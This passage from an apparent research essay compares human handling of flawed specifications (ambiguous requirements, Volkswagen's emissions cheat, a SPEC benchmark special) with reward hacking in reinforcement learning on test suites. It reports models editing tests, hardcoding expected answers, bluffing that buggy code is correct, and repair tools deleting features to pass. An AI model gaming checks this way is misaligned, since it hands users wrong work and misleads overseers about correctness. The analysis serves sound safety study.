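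The engineers assumed the minimum without noticing that they had a choice. With that reading, if large, rapid waves in the tank keep briefly dropping the level below 100 metres, the pumps stay on even when the water is dangerously high. The minimum is arguably the most literal reading of the sentence, but the standard reading in many other branches of engineering would have been the root mean square. A panel of the engineers who built the system would have classified the ambiguity as innocuous.

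Kamsties and colleagues also ran experiments with students at two German universities. Students who translated written requirements into a formal specification language noticed 9% of the ambiguities but interpreted 72% correctly. If both figures describe the same exercise, the students misinterpreted at least 19% of the ambiguities without noticing them. The 28% they did not interpret correctly is close to a direct measurement of u. It is much higher than the cancelled project's one or two serious issues per hundred ambiguous requirements, but the project's figure omits minor and undetected failures, and its developers had spent 180 hours in workshops.

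Searching deliberately for ambiguities helps only a little. Teams of three reviewers who did so for 4.5 hours found 18% of them with a general technique and 25% with one tailored to the type of system.

Most of the ambiguities that cause this trouble can be recognised only by someone who knows the project or its field. In one requirements document, readers found 54 ambiguities of this kind and 4 linguistic ones. The ambiguity in the water tank rule also takes such knowledge to recognise. Ribeiro's thesis concentrates on linguistic ambiguities, so its reassuring result covers only the smaller group.

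A silent misreading can also become permanent. Kamsties and colleagues point out that an engineer who misreads an ambiguous requirement while translating it into a formal language produces a formal requirement that is unambiguous and wrong. The same can happen to anyone who turns requirements into tests. One requirement in the cancelled project specified an overview of old and new values with "difference percentages". All three panel members took this to mean the change in percent and saw no ambiguity. But a tester calculating the expected output must decide whether to divide by the old value or the new one, and may not realise that the developer could decide otherwise.

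### When developers and users seldom talk

The companies in most of these studies gave developers some way to talk to the customer. Open-source projects often let anyone request a feature, but volunteers may not reply. *Towards Better Requirements from the Crowd* (K C, Ghandiparsi and colleagues, 2025) examined 50 randomly chosen feature requests for the messaging app Signal and the social network Mastodon. It found that 12 were ambiguous, 12 were incomplete, and 10 were both.

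The developers sought no clarification on 39 of the 50 requests. They therefore asked nothing about at least 23 of the 34 defective requests, even if the 11 they did ask about were all defective. Their questions were usually about what the user was trying to achieve or whether the idea was feasible, and seldom about what a particular phrase meant.

Developers did not necessarily guess in the remaining cases. They closed some requests as duplicates, some because the feature already existed, and some over privacy or legal concerns, so they built nothing for those requests that could be wrong. K C and colleagues did not check whether the features that developers did add matched what users had wanted. The study therefore shows that asking is rare in these projects, but not that failures are more common. It does suggest caution in applying a value of u from a company with customer workshops to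 a project without them.

### Missing requirements

Developers have more trouble with requirements that are missing from the specification, as the cancelled project suggests. De Bruijn and Dekkers attributed five of its 40 issues to missing requirements. They also re-examined 13 of the 27 "incorrect implementation" issues and, for 9 of them, could find no requirement that the software had violated. So in at least 14 of the 40 issues, testers objected to something that no requirement covered, compared with one issue caused by ambiguity.

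The contractor had accepted these nine complaints as bugs with little discussion because they seemed reasonable. The developers recognised each expectation once someone stated it, but had not met it unprompted. Some of the nine may not have been specification defects. De Bruijn and Dekkers would have classified them as requests for new features, and the customer had deliberately left much of the design to the contractor. Still, missing requirements far outnumbered ambiguities, as they did at Ericsson.

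When a requirement is missing, the reader has no phrase to ask about. A question about something else may reveal the requirement, as in Ferrari's interviews, but only by chance.

Even so, developers must be repairing omissions constantly. Few specifications for a text editor state that saving one file should leave the others unchanged, yet programmers write editors that behave this way. These repairs go unrecorded because the requirement was never written down and nothing went wrong. Researchers can list the ambiguous sentences in a document and find out what happened to each, as Ribeiro did, but they learn only of the omissions that somebody complained about. The studies therefore show that developers fail to repair some omissions, but they don't give the total number of omissions, which is needed to calculate u.

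That seriously limits any comparison with an optimizer, because gaps often come from missing requirements, as in the sorting tests that check only order. A tester who works only from the written requirements is likely to miss whatever they omit.

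## When people are paid for the letter of a specification

Developers repair a faulty specification only if they want to deliver what its author meant. The developers who dealt with ambiguous and missing requirements in the studies above had no obvious reason to want anything else, but an engineer whose bonus depends on passing a test may have one. The difference between developers and optimizers could therefore be due to incentives, and people with an optimizer's incentives would then exploit specifications too. Two well-documented cases, one about car engines and one about compilers, support much of this objection.

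### Volkswagen and the emissions test

In 2006, Volkswagen engineers began designing a diesel engine to meet stricter US limits on nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of harmful pollutants. US law also prohibited "defeat devices", which bypass or disable a required part of a car's emission controls. Testers checked compliance by running a car through published driving patterns on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stands still. A car that met the limits on the rollers therefore passed, even if it exceeded them on the road.

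According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the engineers realised they could not meet the limits with an engine that enough customers would want, and decided to cheat. They wrote software that recognised the published driving patterns. During a test, it ran the emission controls in a mode that satisfied the limits. At other times, it cut the controls back so far that the car emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that about 590,000 cars from model years 2009 to 2016 were involved. Those with larger, 3.0-litre engines emitted up to nine times the limit.

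The engineers also improved the exploit. Around 2012, hardware began to fail in some of the cars, and the engineers suspected that the test mode was putting too much stress on the exhaust system. In 2014 they changed the software so that a car started in road mode and switched to test mode only when it detected a test. They also made the detection more reliable by checking the steering wheel's angle. Volkswagen employees told regulators that the update was meant to improve durability and emissions.

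Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. WVU Today (2015), the university's news service, reports that one of the two Volkswagens tested emitted 15 to 35 times as much NOx as the US standard allowed, and the other 5 to 20 times as much. In software terms, the road was a held-out test. The researchers published their results in March 2014. For the next 18 months, regulators asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions, while its employees blamed innocent technical problems. The EPA, the US environmental regulator, formally accused the company in September 2015.

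The engineers understood what the limits were for, and the company sold the cars as "clean diesel". The law covered this case too, because it banned defeat devices outright. The only gap was in the compliance check, so an inspector who read the law for defects would have found none on this point.

The concealment also lowers measured defect rates. A developer who misunderstands a requirement usually leaves the failure visible, but Volkswagen's engineers worked to keep t, the chance that someone notices a failure and traces it, as low as they could. They succeeded for about five years, and a count of failures traced to the emissions test during that time would have missed every one of these cars.

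### A compiler tuned to a benchmark

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) publishes programs for comparing the speed of computers. For its CPU 2017 benchmarks, it supplies the source code of 43 programs. Whoever runs the test chooses the compiler, the software that translates source code into instructions for a processor. SPEC's tools then time the programs and check that their output is correct. Manufacturers use the scores in their marketing.

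The scores are supposed to predict how fast a computer will run other software, so SPEC (2020) requires that any method of speeding up the benchmarks also help "a class of programs larger than the SPEC CPU 2017 suites". The timing tools cannot check this, because they only run the benchmarks. SPEC employs no independent auditors and states that it assumes testers are honest, though it encourages them to submit results for peer review.

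In SPEC's judgment, Intel's compiler took advantage of the difference. One of the benchmarks, 523.xalancbmk_r, converts XML documents into other formats. In a ruling attached to a result for an xFusion server, SPEC (2023) found that the compiler sped up this program with "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" and that the technique had little use elsewhere. SPEC stopped publishing results that relied on the technique and added a warning to those already in its database, more than 2,600 by Tom's Hardware's count.

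ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* estimates that the technique raised overall scores by a single-digit percentage. It compares an affected server with one that had a slightly faster processor and a later compiler, from which Intel had removed the technique. The second server was faster on nine of ten benchmarks but markedly slower on 523.xalancbmk_r. The comparison is rough because the machines differ, but that slowdown is hard to explain except by the removal of the technique.

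A small change in the overall score can hide a large change in a single benchmark. The overall score is the geometric mean of ten ratios, so multiplying one ratio by k multiplies the score by k^(1/10). To raise the score by 5% by speeding up only one benchmark, a compiler has to make that benchmark run about 63% faster, since 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63.

SPEC did not explain in its ruling how it had discovered the technique. ServeTheHome noticed that the warnings appeared only after Intel had dropped it, and suspected that SPEC had known for some time. It is also unclear what Intel's engineers intended. Compiler writers routinely use benchmarks to find improvements, and SPEC concedes in its rules that it is sometimes hard to distinguish a legitimate optimization from one that targets only the benchmarks. The case is therefore weaker evidence of deliberate exploitation than Volkswagen's, although the effect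 on the scores does not depend on intent.

SPEC has since tried to make the purpose of its rule testable. The rules for CPU 2026, a set of 52 benchmarks released in May (SPEC, 2026), prohibit "benchmark specials", methods tuned so narrowly to a benchmark that they would not reasonably apply to independent, real-world code. A method counts as one if, for example, it is triggered by a file name specific to SPEC or depends on information that only the benchmark could have supplied. A vendor can defend a method by showing that it speeds up at least one independent piece of real-world code by more than 1.75%, comparing the median of ten runs with and without it. If the evidence is mixed or inconclusive, SPEC uses less precise criteria.

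The new test is harder to exploit, but a technique that speeds up a benchmark by 60% and one outside program by 2% could still pass if nobody can show that it relies on knowledge of the benchmark. SPEC anticipates such cases and reserves the right to review them.

### What the two cases say about incentives

The objection is right that people exploit checkers. In both cases, written rules forbade what the skilled engineers did, or what SPEC later decided they had done, so knowing the intent was evidently not enough to make them deliver it.

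Both exploits also outscored the honest alternatives. Volkswagen's engineers turned to cheating after concluding that no honest design would satisfy both the regulators and the market, and Intel's technique produced higher scores than ordinary compilation. In the sorting example, by contrast, an honest solution would have scored just as well as the function that returns an empty list. The two cases are good evidence that people exploit a gap when an honest solution would leave them worse off, but they provide little evidence of what people do otherwise.

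Nobody can calculate an exploit rate from these cases either. They are famous because somebody caught the exploit, and we don't know how many engineers faced similar temptations and resisted, or gave in without being caught. The rate would also depend heavily on the unit counted. One software design affected 590,000 cars and one compiler technique affected over 2,600 results, but someone counting defects in the checkers would record one in each case.

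### Fixed-price software contracts

Software suppliers can face a milder version of the same temptation. Under a fixed-price contract, the customer pays a set amount for software that meets a specification, so any time the supplier spends on something the specification omits reduces its profit. A supplier that notices a missing requirement can add it for free, or it can deliver exactly what the specification describes and charge for the rest as a change. If the final payment depends on acceptance tests, those tests are a checker, just as a test suite is in training.

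A supplier who delivers to the letter in this way need not deceive anyone. The supplier may even tell the customer about the gap, since a change request is a chance to earn more. This is quite different from Volkswagen's conduct, and probably less harmful, because the customer learns of the problem and can decide whether to pay for the change.

Suppliers also have reasons to do more than the document requires. A supplier who wants another contract from the customer, or a good reference, may lose more by arguing over a missing feature than by building it. The contractor on the cancelled Dutch project accepted nine complaints as bugs even though no requirement covered them. Concern for reputation is a weaker incentive when the customer cannot see the fault, or when the supplier doesn't expect to work with the customer again.

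The law supplies some of what a contract leaves out. English law, for instance, generally implies a term that a business providing a service will use reasonable care and skill. That term would help a customer whose sorting function returned an empty list. It would help much less in a dispute over whether a missing report was part of the job, because a careful, skilful programmer could have read the specification either way.

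Courts do not always enforce the purpose of a specification over its wording. In the High Court's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), about 1.6 million claimants accused carmakers including Mercedes-Benz, Ford and Renault-Nissan of fitting defeat devices to diesel cars. Both sides agreed that the emission limits applied only during the test. The court held that a defeat device had to sense the test and operate with the purpose of making the emission controls work better during it. Weaker controls on the road were not enough.

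The court rejected most of the main allegations but ruled against some devices in Mercedes and Peugeot-Citroën cars. The carmakers had argued that their case was fundamentally different from Volkswagen's and that emission controls may legitimately behave differently in different conditions (Claims Journal, *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions*, 2026). The claimants' lawyers said they would seek permission to appeal (Leigh Day, *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment*, 2026).

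Under the court's reading, a car can comply with the law and still pollute far more on the road than in the laboratory. The emphasis on purpose also fits people better than optimizers. An automated search that tuned an engine against the test cycle might find settings that work well only on that cycle, even if no engineer intended this. It is unclear how a court would apply the definition to such a result.

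### Contracts that work while incomplete

Most contracts leave a great deal out, and most still work. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) uses this fact to compare contracts with the rewards designers give artificial agents. In economics, a principal wants something done, and an agent, whose interests may differ, does it. An ideal contract would state what the agent must do in every possible situation. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020), which restates the argument, calls this a complete contingent contract and notes that attempts to write one produce complex and strange documents. Real contracts are therefore usually, and perhaps necessarily, incomplete. A reward function is incomplete in the same way when it differs from what the people affected by the agent value.

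The main argument is that a human contract can be short because existing law, custom and shared norms fill in much of what it omits. Suppose a supplier agrees to write a program that exports a company's customer list, and the contract never mentions keeping the original. A program that deletes the list after exporting it would meet the wording, but both parties would regard it as a breach.

An artificial agent is not guided by custom unless its designers build that in. If it is rewarded only for exporting a list, a program that also deletes the original scores just as well. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose research on agents that can reproduce how people connect an incomplete contract to the norms around it.

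Outside norms tell people what an incomplete agreement means and give them a reason to honour it. The Volkswagen case suggests that understanding is not enough, since the engineers knew what was required but lacked a strong enough reason to comply. An agent that could work out every implied term might likewise ignore them all if nothing in its training rewarded compliance.

A penalty can also come too late to prevent the violation. Volkswagen agreed in January 2017 to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, on top of earlier settlements of $14.7 billion and $1 billion, about eight years after the first of the cars went on sale. People can anticipate such a penalty and be deterred by it, even if these engineers were not. In reinforcement learning, a penalty affects what a model learns only if someone feeds it back into training.

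### Measuring cooperation among people

If incentives matter this much, some of the human data probably include readers who were not trying to deliver the intent. Suppose a share a of the developers behind a defect rate gain by keeping to the letter, and leave a given defect unrepaired with probability u₁. The others do so with probability u₀. The average for the whole group is then

u = (1 − a) × u₀ + a × u₁

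With invented values of a = 0.1, u₀ = 0.2 and u₁ = 0.8, the average is 0.26. Replacing everyone with a reader who keeps to the letter would roughly triple the number of unrepaired defects, and would have quadrupled it if the original group had been entirely cooperative. The more self-interested the developers in a study were, the less its defect rate understates failure under an optimizer.

Researchers could in principle estimate the effect of cooperation by comparing fixed-price projects with hourly ones, or suppliers who expect more work with suppliers who don't. They would count how often each group delivers software that meets the specification but disappoints the customer. Students whose instructors grade their programs with hidden tests offer another comparison.

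Contracts would complicate the comparison because they affect more than the developer's willingness to repair. A customer who expects a supplier to follow a specification to the letter may write it more carefully, which lowers d, the share of requirements with a defect. Under a fixed price, the cause of a failure determines who pays for it, so the supplier has a reason to call a complaint a change request, while the customer has a reason to call it a bug. They may argue over problems that colleagues in one company would fix without recording. The number of traced failures could then rise even if developers repaired as many defects as before.

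Even a clean estimate would describe people who need time to find each exploit and can lose their jobs or reputations over it. Although it would capture the effect of weaker cooperation, it would leave out the effect of a search that can try thousands of candidates when the only penalty is a lower score.

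## How reinforcement learning uses a specification

At each step of verifiable-reward training, the model attempts a task, the checker scores the attempts, and an update reinforces those that score well. A specification's wording and tests affect this step differently, so a defect in the wording may not do the same harm as a defect in the tests.

### One training step

In the coding stage of *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training an open language model, the model writes 64 attempts at each of 128 programming problems, or 8,192 in all. A program extracts the code from each attempt and runs it on up to 50 of the problem's tests. An attempt scores 1 if it passes all of them and 0 otherwise.

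The update then compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, an attempt's advantage is its score minus the group's average score, divided by the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out the advantages when a share p of the group passes:

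advantage of a pass = √((1 − p)/p)

advantage of a failure = −√(p/(1 − p))

A passing attempt has an advantage of about 3.9 if it is the only one of 16 to pass, but an advantage of 1 if half of them pass. The update therefore reinforces a rare pass more strongly than a common one, whether or not the attempt does what the author of the task wanted.

If all attempts at a task pass, or all fail, the model learns nothing from that task because there are no better or worse attempts to compare. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi reports discarding the attempts at such tasks. Each training step used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each, or about 25,000 attempts in total.

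### The text and the checker

In this step, the model reads the specification before it writes anything, and the checker then scores the model's output against it. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes 1,700 training tasks of this kind, each with a visible specification and hidden checks of the requested behaviour.

The text influences which attempts the model writes, but only the checker determines the scores used to update the model. Adding "keep every element" to the request for a sorting function would probably make empty lists rarer at the start of training, but tests that check only the order would still give them the full reward.

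The human defect rates mostly count flaws in a specification's prose. An ambiguous sentence may lead a model to misread a task, but the misreading earns a reward only if the checker accepts it. A model therefore has much more to exploit in a clear request with weak tests than in a badly written one with thorough tests. Defects in the prose matter more if someone writes the tests from it and copies its omissions.

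A mismatch can also penalize honest attempts. If the tests require a particular error message that the text never mentions, a correct program with a different message scores 0, and training makes similar programs less likely.

AI companies chose tests as checkers partly to avoid exploits. The main alternative was a reward model, a neural network trained to predict how good an answer is. DeepSeek explains in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because they were prone to reward hacking in large-scale training. It ran code against predefined test cases instead. A test suite is harder to exploit than a reward model, but it still accepts incorrect code when no test exposes the error.

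### How the reward changes the odds

Trainers often add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so that the model doesn't lose other abilities. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities of possible attempts have moved from the old ones. Training then tries to maximise the average reward minus β times this divergence, where a smaller β allows more drift. The best possible solution has a simple form:

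new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β)

The symbol ∝ means that the results must still be scaled to add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a belief update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The specification's text affects the prior, and the checker determines the reward.

With a reward of 0 or 1 and β = 0.1, the formula multiplies the weight of every passing attempt by exp(10), about 22,000, and leaves the weight of failures unchanged. Let h be the chance that an attempt by the starting model is an honest pass, which passes the checker and meets the intent, and let e be the chance that it is an exploit. Both earn the same reward, so both grow by the same factor and their ratio stays the same. As β approaches zero, failures disappear and the share of exploits among all attempts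 tends to

e/(e + h)

The table applies this to two invented tasks. The starting model has a one in 10,000 chance of writing an exploit on each, but one task is much harder to solve without an exploit.

| | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Honest passes before training (h) | 5% | 0.001% |
| Exploits before training (e) | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Exploits after training with β = 0.1 | 0.2% | 64% |
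| Exploits as β approaches zero | 0.2% | 91% |

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves that the limit is the starting model restricted to attempts that pass. Ideal training of this kind removes failures and keeps the different kinds of pass in their original proportions.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested something close to this prediction on short Python problems with about three tests each. Before reinforcement learning, Zhang sampled 16 attempts per problem from the starting model and measured the share of passing attempts that failed a much larger held-out suite. This share estimates e/(e + h). Zhang then trained the model on the original tests. Problems with a high share before training tended to have a high share during it, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The overall share did not grow over 400 training steps.

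The models were small and the training runs were short. Zhang's audit of one model's false passes confirmed only about 48% as wrong programs, and many of the rest came from faults in the held-out tests. Still, the result is good evidence that the starting model's tendencies can predict where exploits will appear, at least for accidental exploits, where a wrong program happens to pass.

We can't work out what share of the accepted attempts are wrong from the scores alone. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that if the checker is the only source of information about correctness, the training record looks the same no matter which accepted attempts are wrong. To estimate the share, someone has to examine some of the attempts independently, as Zhang did.

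### Why hard tasks should attract exploits

Exploits take over the harder task in the table because h is small, while e is unchanged. We should expect h to fall as tasks get harder, almost by definition, but e need not, because returning an empty list or switching off a test takes a few lines of code however hard the real problem is. Exploits should therefore concentrate on tasks that the model can rarely solve, which researchers can check by comparing easy and hard coding tasks.

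The prediction fails if e falls as fast as h. A difficult problem may have more tests, or tests that only a nearly correct program can pass. The model may then find neither an honest solution nor an exploit.

Models also behave differently when they are stuck. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave OpenAI's o4-mini arithmetic puzzles in an environment where it could edit the tests. The model occasionally edited them when it could not find a correct solution. When a model does this, a task's difficulty raises e as well as lowering h.

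The same formula applies to search without training. If someone keeps drawing attempts from a model until one passes, the chance that the accepted attempt is an exploit is e/(e + h). *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied this procedure on two standard sets of programming problems and found that weaker models had higher rates of false passes, as we would expect if they have a smaller h. Drawing more attempts does not lower this rate, so it can't make up for a weaker model's false passes.

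How trainers select tasks may make the problem worse. *Rufus-Air* removed coding problems that the starting model solved in all four trial attempts, since the model had little left to learn from them, and kept those that it failed every time. This makes sense for teaching new skills, but it shifts training towards tasks with a low h. *Rufus-Air* also required a stronger model to have passed each problem's tests at least once, to show that the problem was solvable. This check relies on the same tests, so it would not remove a problem that the stronger model could pass only by an exploit.

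On a hard task, a group of attempts may contain an exploit but no genuine pass. Training then reinforces only the exploit. Zhang found that in 12 to 14% of the groups with at least one pass, every pass was false.

The same gap in a test suite may be almost harmless when a task is easy for the model, but account for most of the passing solutions when the task is hard. Better models could reduce the exploit share by raising h, unless they also become better at finding exploits.

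### The chance of finding an exploit

An update can reinforce an exploit only after the model has produced it. If each attempt has an independent chance e of being an exploit, the chance of at least one in N attempts is

1 − (1 − e)^N

If each independent attempt has a probability e = 0.0001 of finding the exploit, the chance of finding it at least once is 9.5% in 1,000 attempts and over 99.99% in 100,000. For a person who wrote ten versions of the program with the same probability each time, the chance would be about 0.1%. But developers don't try programs at random. Volkswagen's engineers, for example, found their exploit by looking for it.

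A training run may make far fewer than 100,000 attempts at any one task. At 16 attempts per visit, reaching that number would take 6,250 visits to the same task. But some exploits, such as editing the test file, work on many tasks, so attempts at all those tasks count towards N. Xiaomi's run would pass 100,000 attempts across all tasks in four steps. Training is therefore much more likely to find a general exploit than a gap in one particular test suite, even if both have the same e.

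How strongly training reinforces an exploit depends partly on how common exploits are relative to honest passes. On the easier task in the table, 1,000 attempts would contain about 50 honest passes and probably no exploit, so the honest passes would get most of the reinforcement. On the harder task, 100,000 attempts would contain about ten exploits and one honest pass, so most of the reinforcement would go to the exploits.

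Honest solutions can be very rare even on problems a model is able to solve. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) sampled 10,000 attempts at each problem in a set of mathematics problems, and for many of the problems only a small fraction were correct.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats each task separately and assumes that training reaches the best possible solution. In practice, training updates one set of parameters for all tasks, so what the model learns on one task affects the others.

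In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) isolated this effect in a small model that learned 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong one. Before training, about 13% of the answers that passed were wrong. When each wrong answer earned a reward on only one problem, training reduced this share to 2.5%, because it penalised the same answer on the other 63. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, the share ended at 16% on average but varied widely between runs. At a higher learning rate, which makes each update larger, the share rose by 60 percentage points. The pattern disappeared when Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the model.

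They also compared two ways of repairing a faulty checker. One removed a wrong answer that the checker accepted on every problem, and the other removed wrong answers that it accepted only on single problems. Both removed the same number of wrong answers, counting each problem separately, so a defect rate would count the repairs as equal. After training, the model's true accuracy was up to 38 percentage points higher when the shared answer had been removed.

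A model that learns an exploit on one task can also develop a different exploit on another. Khalifa and colleagues trained models on the arithmetic puzzles, where the models learned to tamper with the tests. When they then gave the models ordinary programming problems, the models copied the expected answers into their code. In one model, the share of test-passing solutions to these problems that an automated monitor classed as exploits rose from 4% to 41%.

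The formula also holds only if exploits and honest passes receive exactly the same reward. If an exploit scores higher by δ, the ratio e/h grows by a factor of exp(δ/β). With β = 0.01, a bonus of 0.1 would multiply the ratio by about 22,000 and raise the exploit share on the easier task from 0.2% to about 98%. A length penalty could create such a bonus by accident. In an earlier stage on mathematics and puzzles, the *Rufus-Air* team penalised answers for being longer than the shortest correct one in the group, where "correct" meant accepted by the checker. If that shortest answer were an exploit, longer honest answers would lose reward. The team did not use this penalty in its coding stage.

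An exploit that always works earns more on average than an honest strategy that sometimes fails, even when the reward for success is the same. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) asked models whether a program contained a bug. The answer "correct" always earned a reward of b, because tests can't prove that a program is correct. The answer "buggy" earned r, but only if the model also gave an input on which the program failed. If a fraction p of the model's inputs expose the bug, then answering "buggy" for a buggy program earns pr on average, while falsely answering "correct" earns b.

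They predicted that the model would stay honest if pr/b was greater than 1. Across seven set-ups, no run above that threshold ended with the model bluffing on nearly every buggy program. In six of the set-ups, runs far enough below the threshold did. Some runs just below it avoided this outcome because the model became better at finding bugs before bluffing took over. But when the reward for honest reports was much higher, at a ratio of 3, two models reported bugs in about half of the correct programs.

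Chance also matters. Random scoring errors tend to cancel out over many attempts, but a gap lets the same wrong program pass every time. Attempts that happen to appear early can also gain a lead that later updates increase, especially without a penalty for drift, which *Rufus-Air* left out for most of its coding stage. Dymetman points out that if only the reward counts, every mixture of passing attempts is equally good. In a toy experiment with nine passing outputs, weakening the penalty led the model to put over 99% of its probability on one output, which it could produce by repeating the same symbol. A real model that collapsed this way could produce only exploits or none, and e/(e + h) would not describe either case.

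Finally, reinforcement learning can multiply an exploit's probability only if the exploit turns up in training. Only two of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning alone began to exploit the puzzles. The researchers then had models imitate about 15,600 of o4-mini's solutions before the reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the tests, and 1.2% of those were exploits. One model that had not exploited the puzzles before now did so in 96% of cases, although another still almost never did.

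Some of these models also got worse at solving the puzzles honestly, which the formula does not predict. Li and colleagues suggest that Khalifa's results differ from Zhang's because tampering with the tests works on every puzzle, while the gaps in Zhang's tests were specific to each problem. This explanation fits their multiplication experiment, but they have not tested it on the models in either study.

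### Goodhart's law and definitions of reward hacking

People worried about this kind of failure long before anyone trained language models on test suites. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The formula shows one way this can happen. Suppose a model makes equally many attempts at the two tasks in the table. Before training, nearly all of its passes come from the easier task, and 0.4% of all its passes are exploits. After strong optimization, it passes both tasks every time, and about 46% of its passes are exploits. The exploit share rises even though it is unchanged within each task, because half of the passes now come from the harder task, where most passes were already exploits.

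Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They compare a proxy reward, which the optimizer receives, with the true reward, which reflects what the designer wants. A proxy is unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. By this definition, almost any checker that accepts some wrong solutions is hackable. A model that solves a task half the time and never exploits the checker has a proxy reward and a true reward of 0.5. A model that exploits the checker 60% of the time and otherwise fails has a higher proxy reward, 0.6, but a true reward of zero.

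Skalse and colleagues proved that if the set of possible behaviours is large enough, an unhackable proxy must either rank them exactly as the true reward does or be trivial, for example by giving them all the same score. Their second theorem shows that more useful unhackable proxies exist when there are only finitely many behaviours to choose from. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the first result and corrects the conditions of the second. The first is more relevant to a language model, which can vary its probabilities continuously.

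The definition describes a possible outcome that training may never reach. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains geometrically why more optimization often, but not always, harms the true reward. Training can improve both the proxy and the true reward until it reaches the limit of what the model can do. To raise the proxy further, it then has to change direction, and if the two rewards differ enough, the new direction lowers the true reward.

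*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes that reward hacking occurs when the optimized model has a lower true reward than the model it started from. Under the simple formula, true reward never falls below its starting level. Even on the harder task, honest passes rise from one in 100,000 attempts to about one in 11, while exploits rise to ten in 11. By this measure, the trained model is more useful than before, although most of the work it delivers is wrong. Khalifa's models that lost the ability to solve puzzles honestly did meet the definition. Two researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same training run if one counts exploits and the other looks for a decline in true performance.

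## Specifications given to repair programs and compilers

Software engineers gave specifications to automated search long before anyone trained language models on tests. Automated repair tools look for a change that makes a faulty program pass its tests, which developers usually wrote for their own use. Compilers look for fast machine code within the rules of a programming language, and programmers have their own understanding of those rules. Neither kind of tool learns from a reward, but both work from specifications that people also use.

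### How GenProg searches

GenProg, the repair tool that made a sorting program return an empty list instead of fixing it, starts from a faulty program and a test suite. At least one test fails, which exposes the bug. The others pass and are meant to protect what already works. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, by Smith, Barr and colleagues, describes the search roughly as follows.

1. GenProg runs the tests and picks places to change among the statements that execute when a test fails.
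2. It makes a population of random variants by deleting code at those places or copying in code from elsewhere in the same program.
3. It runs the tests on each variant and gives the variant a score, a weighted count of the tests it passes.
4. It draws variants at random, guided by the scores, and combines and alters them to make the next generation.

GenProg searches for a repair by copying existing code within the program, because a program with faulty logic in one place often implements the same logic correctly elsewhere. It cannot write new expressions. The search stops when a variant of the program passes every test or time runs out. GenProg takes no requirements as input, so the tests are its entire specification.

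The test score gives GenProg little guidance. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, point out that most bugs in GenProg's main benchmark have only one failing test. The unrepaired program is therefore one test short of a full score, and no intermediate score can show that a variant is getting closer. RSRepair, a similar tool that guesses at random, reportedly found patches in fewer trials than GenProg.

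### Patches that removed the feature

GenProg's developers reported that it had repaired 55 of 105 bugs in large open-source programs. Qi and colleagues examined the patches and found correct ones for only two of the bugs. (They also concluded that 36 of the 105 "bugs" were deliberate changes to what the program did.)

| | Patches | Bugs with at least one such patch |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as repairs | 414 | 55 |
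| Correct output on every input in the test suite | 110 | 18 |
| Correct | 5 | 2 |

Most of the 414 patches did not produce correct output on the test suite's own inputs, but they passed because the scripts that ran the tests did not check the output properly. For the image library libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program finished with exit code 0, which normally means no error occurred. Of the 155 patches GenProg produced for libtiff, 137 gave wrong output on at least one test input.

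Patches to PHP, a programming language, could interfere with their own grading. The test script was written in PHP, and GenProg's set-up ran it on the patched version. If a patch crashed PHP, the test script crashed too, and the set-up counted this as a pass because it did not check the part of the result that records crashes.

The libtiff scripts are the better evidence about specifications. As Qi and colleagues understand it, libtiff's own developers wrote the scripts, and a developer working on an image library would presumably notice if a change ruined the images. The PHP fault arose when researchers connected GenProg to the tests, so it is weak evidence about the specifications developers use.

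Even among the 110 patches that gave correct output on every test input, 104 amounted to deleting functionality, either by removing a line or block of code or by making a function stop early. Often the only test that used a feature was the one that exposed the bug, so deleting the feature removed the bug without making any other test fail. Patches for the compression program gzip damaged its ability to decompress ordinary files. Another patch removed a faulty safety check from libtiff, which reopened a security hole that let a remote attacker run code.

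Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality, to see how much GenProg's more elaborate search added. Kali found patches that passed the tests for 27 bugs and correct patches for three, compared with 18 and two for GenProg.

The exploit rate depends heavily on the checker and on whether patches or bugs are counted. With the original scripts as the checker, 409 of 414 patches were exploits, and 53 of the 105 bugs had only exploits as patches. With a checker that compares the outputs properly, 105 of 110 patches were exploits, and 16 of the 105 bugs had only exploits.

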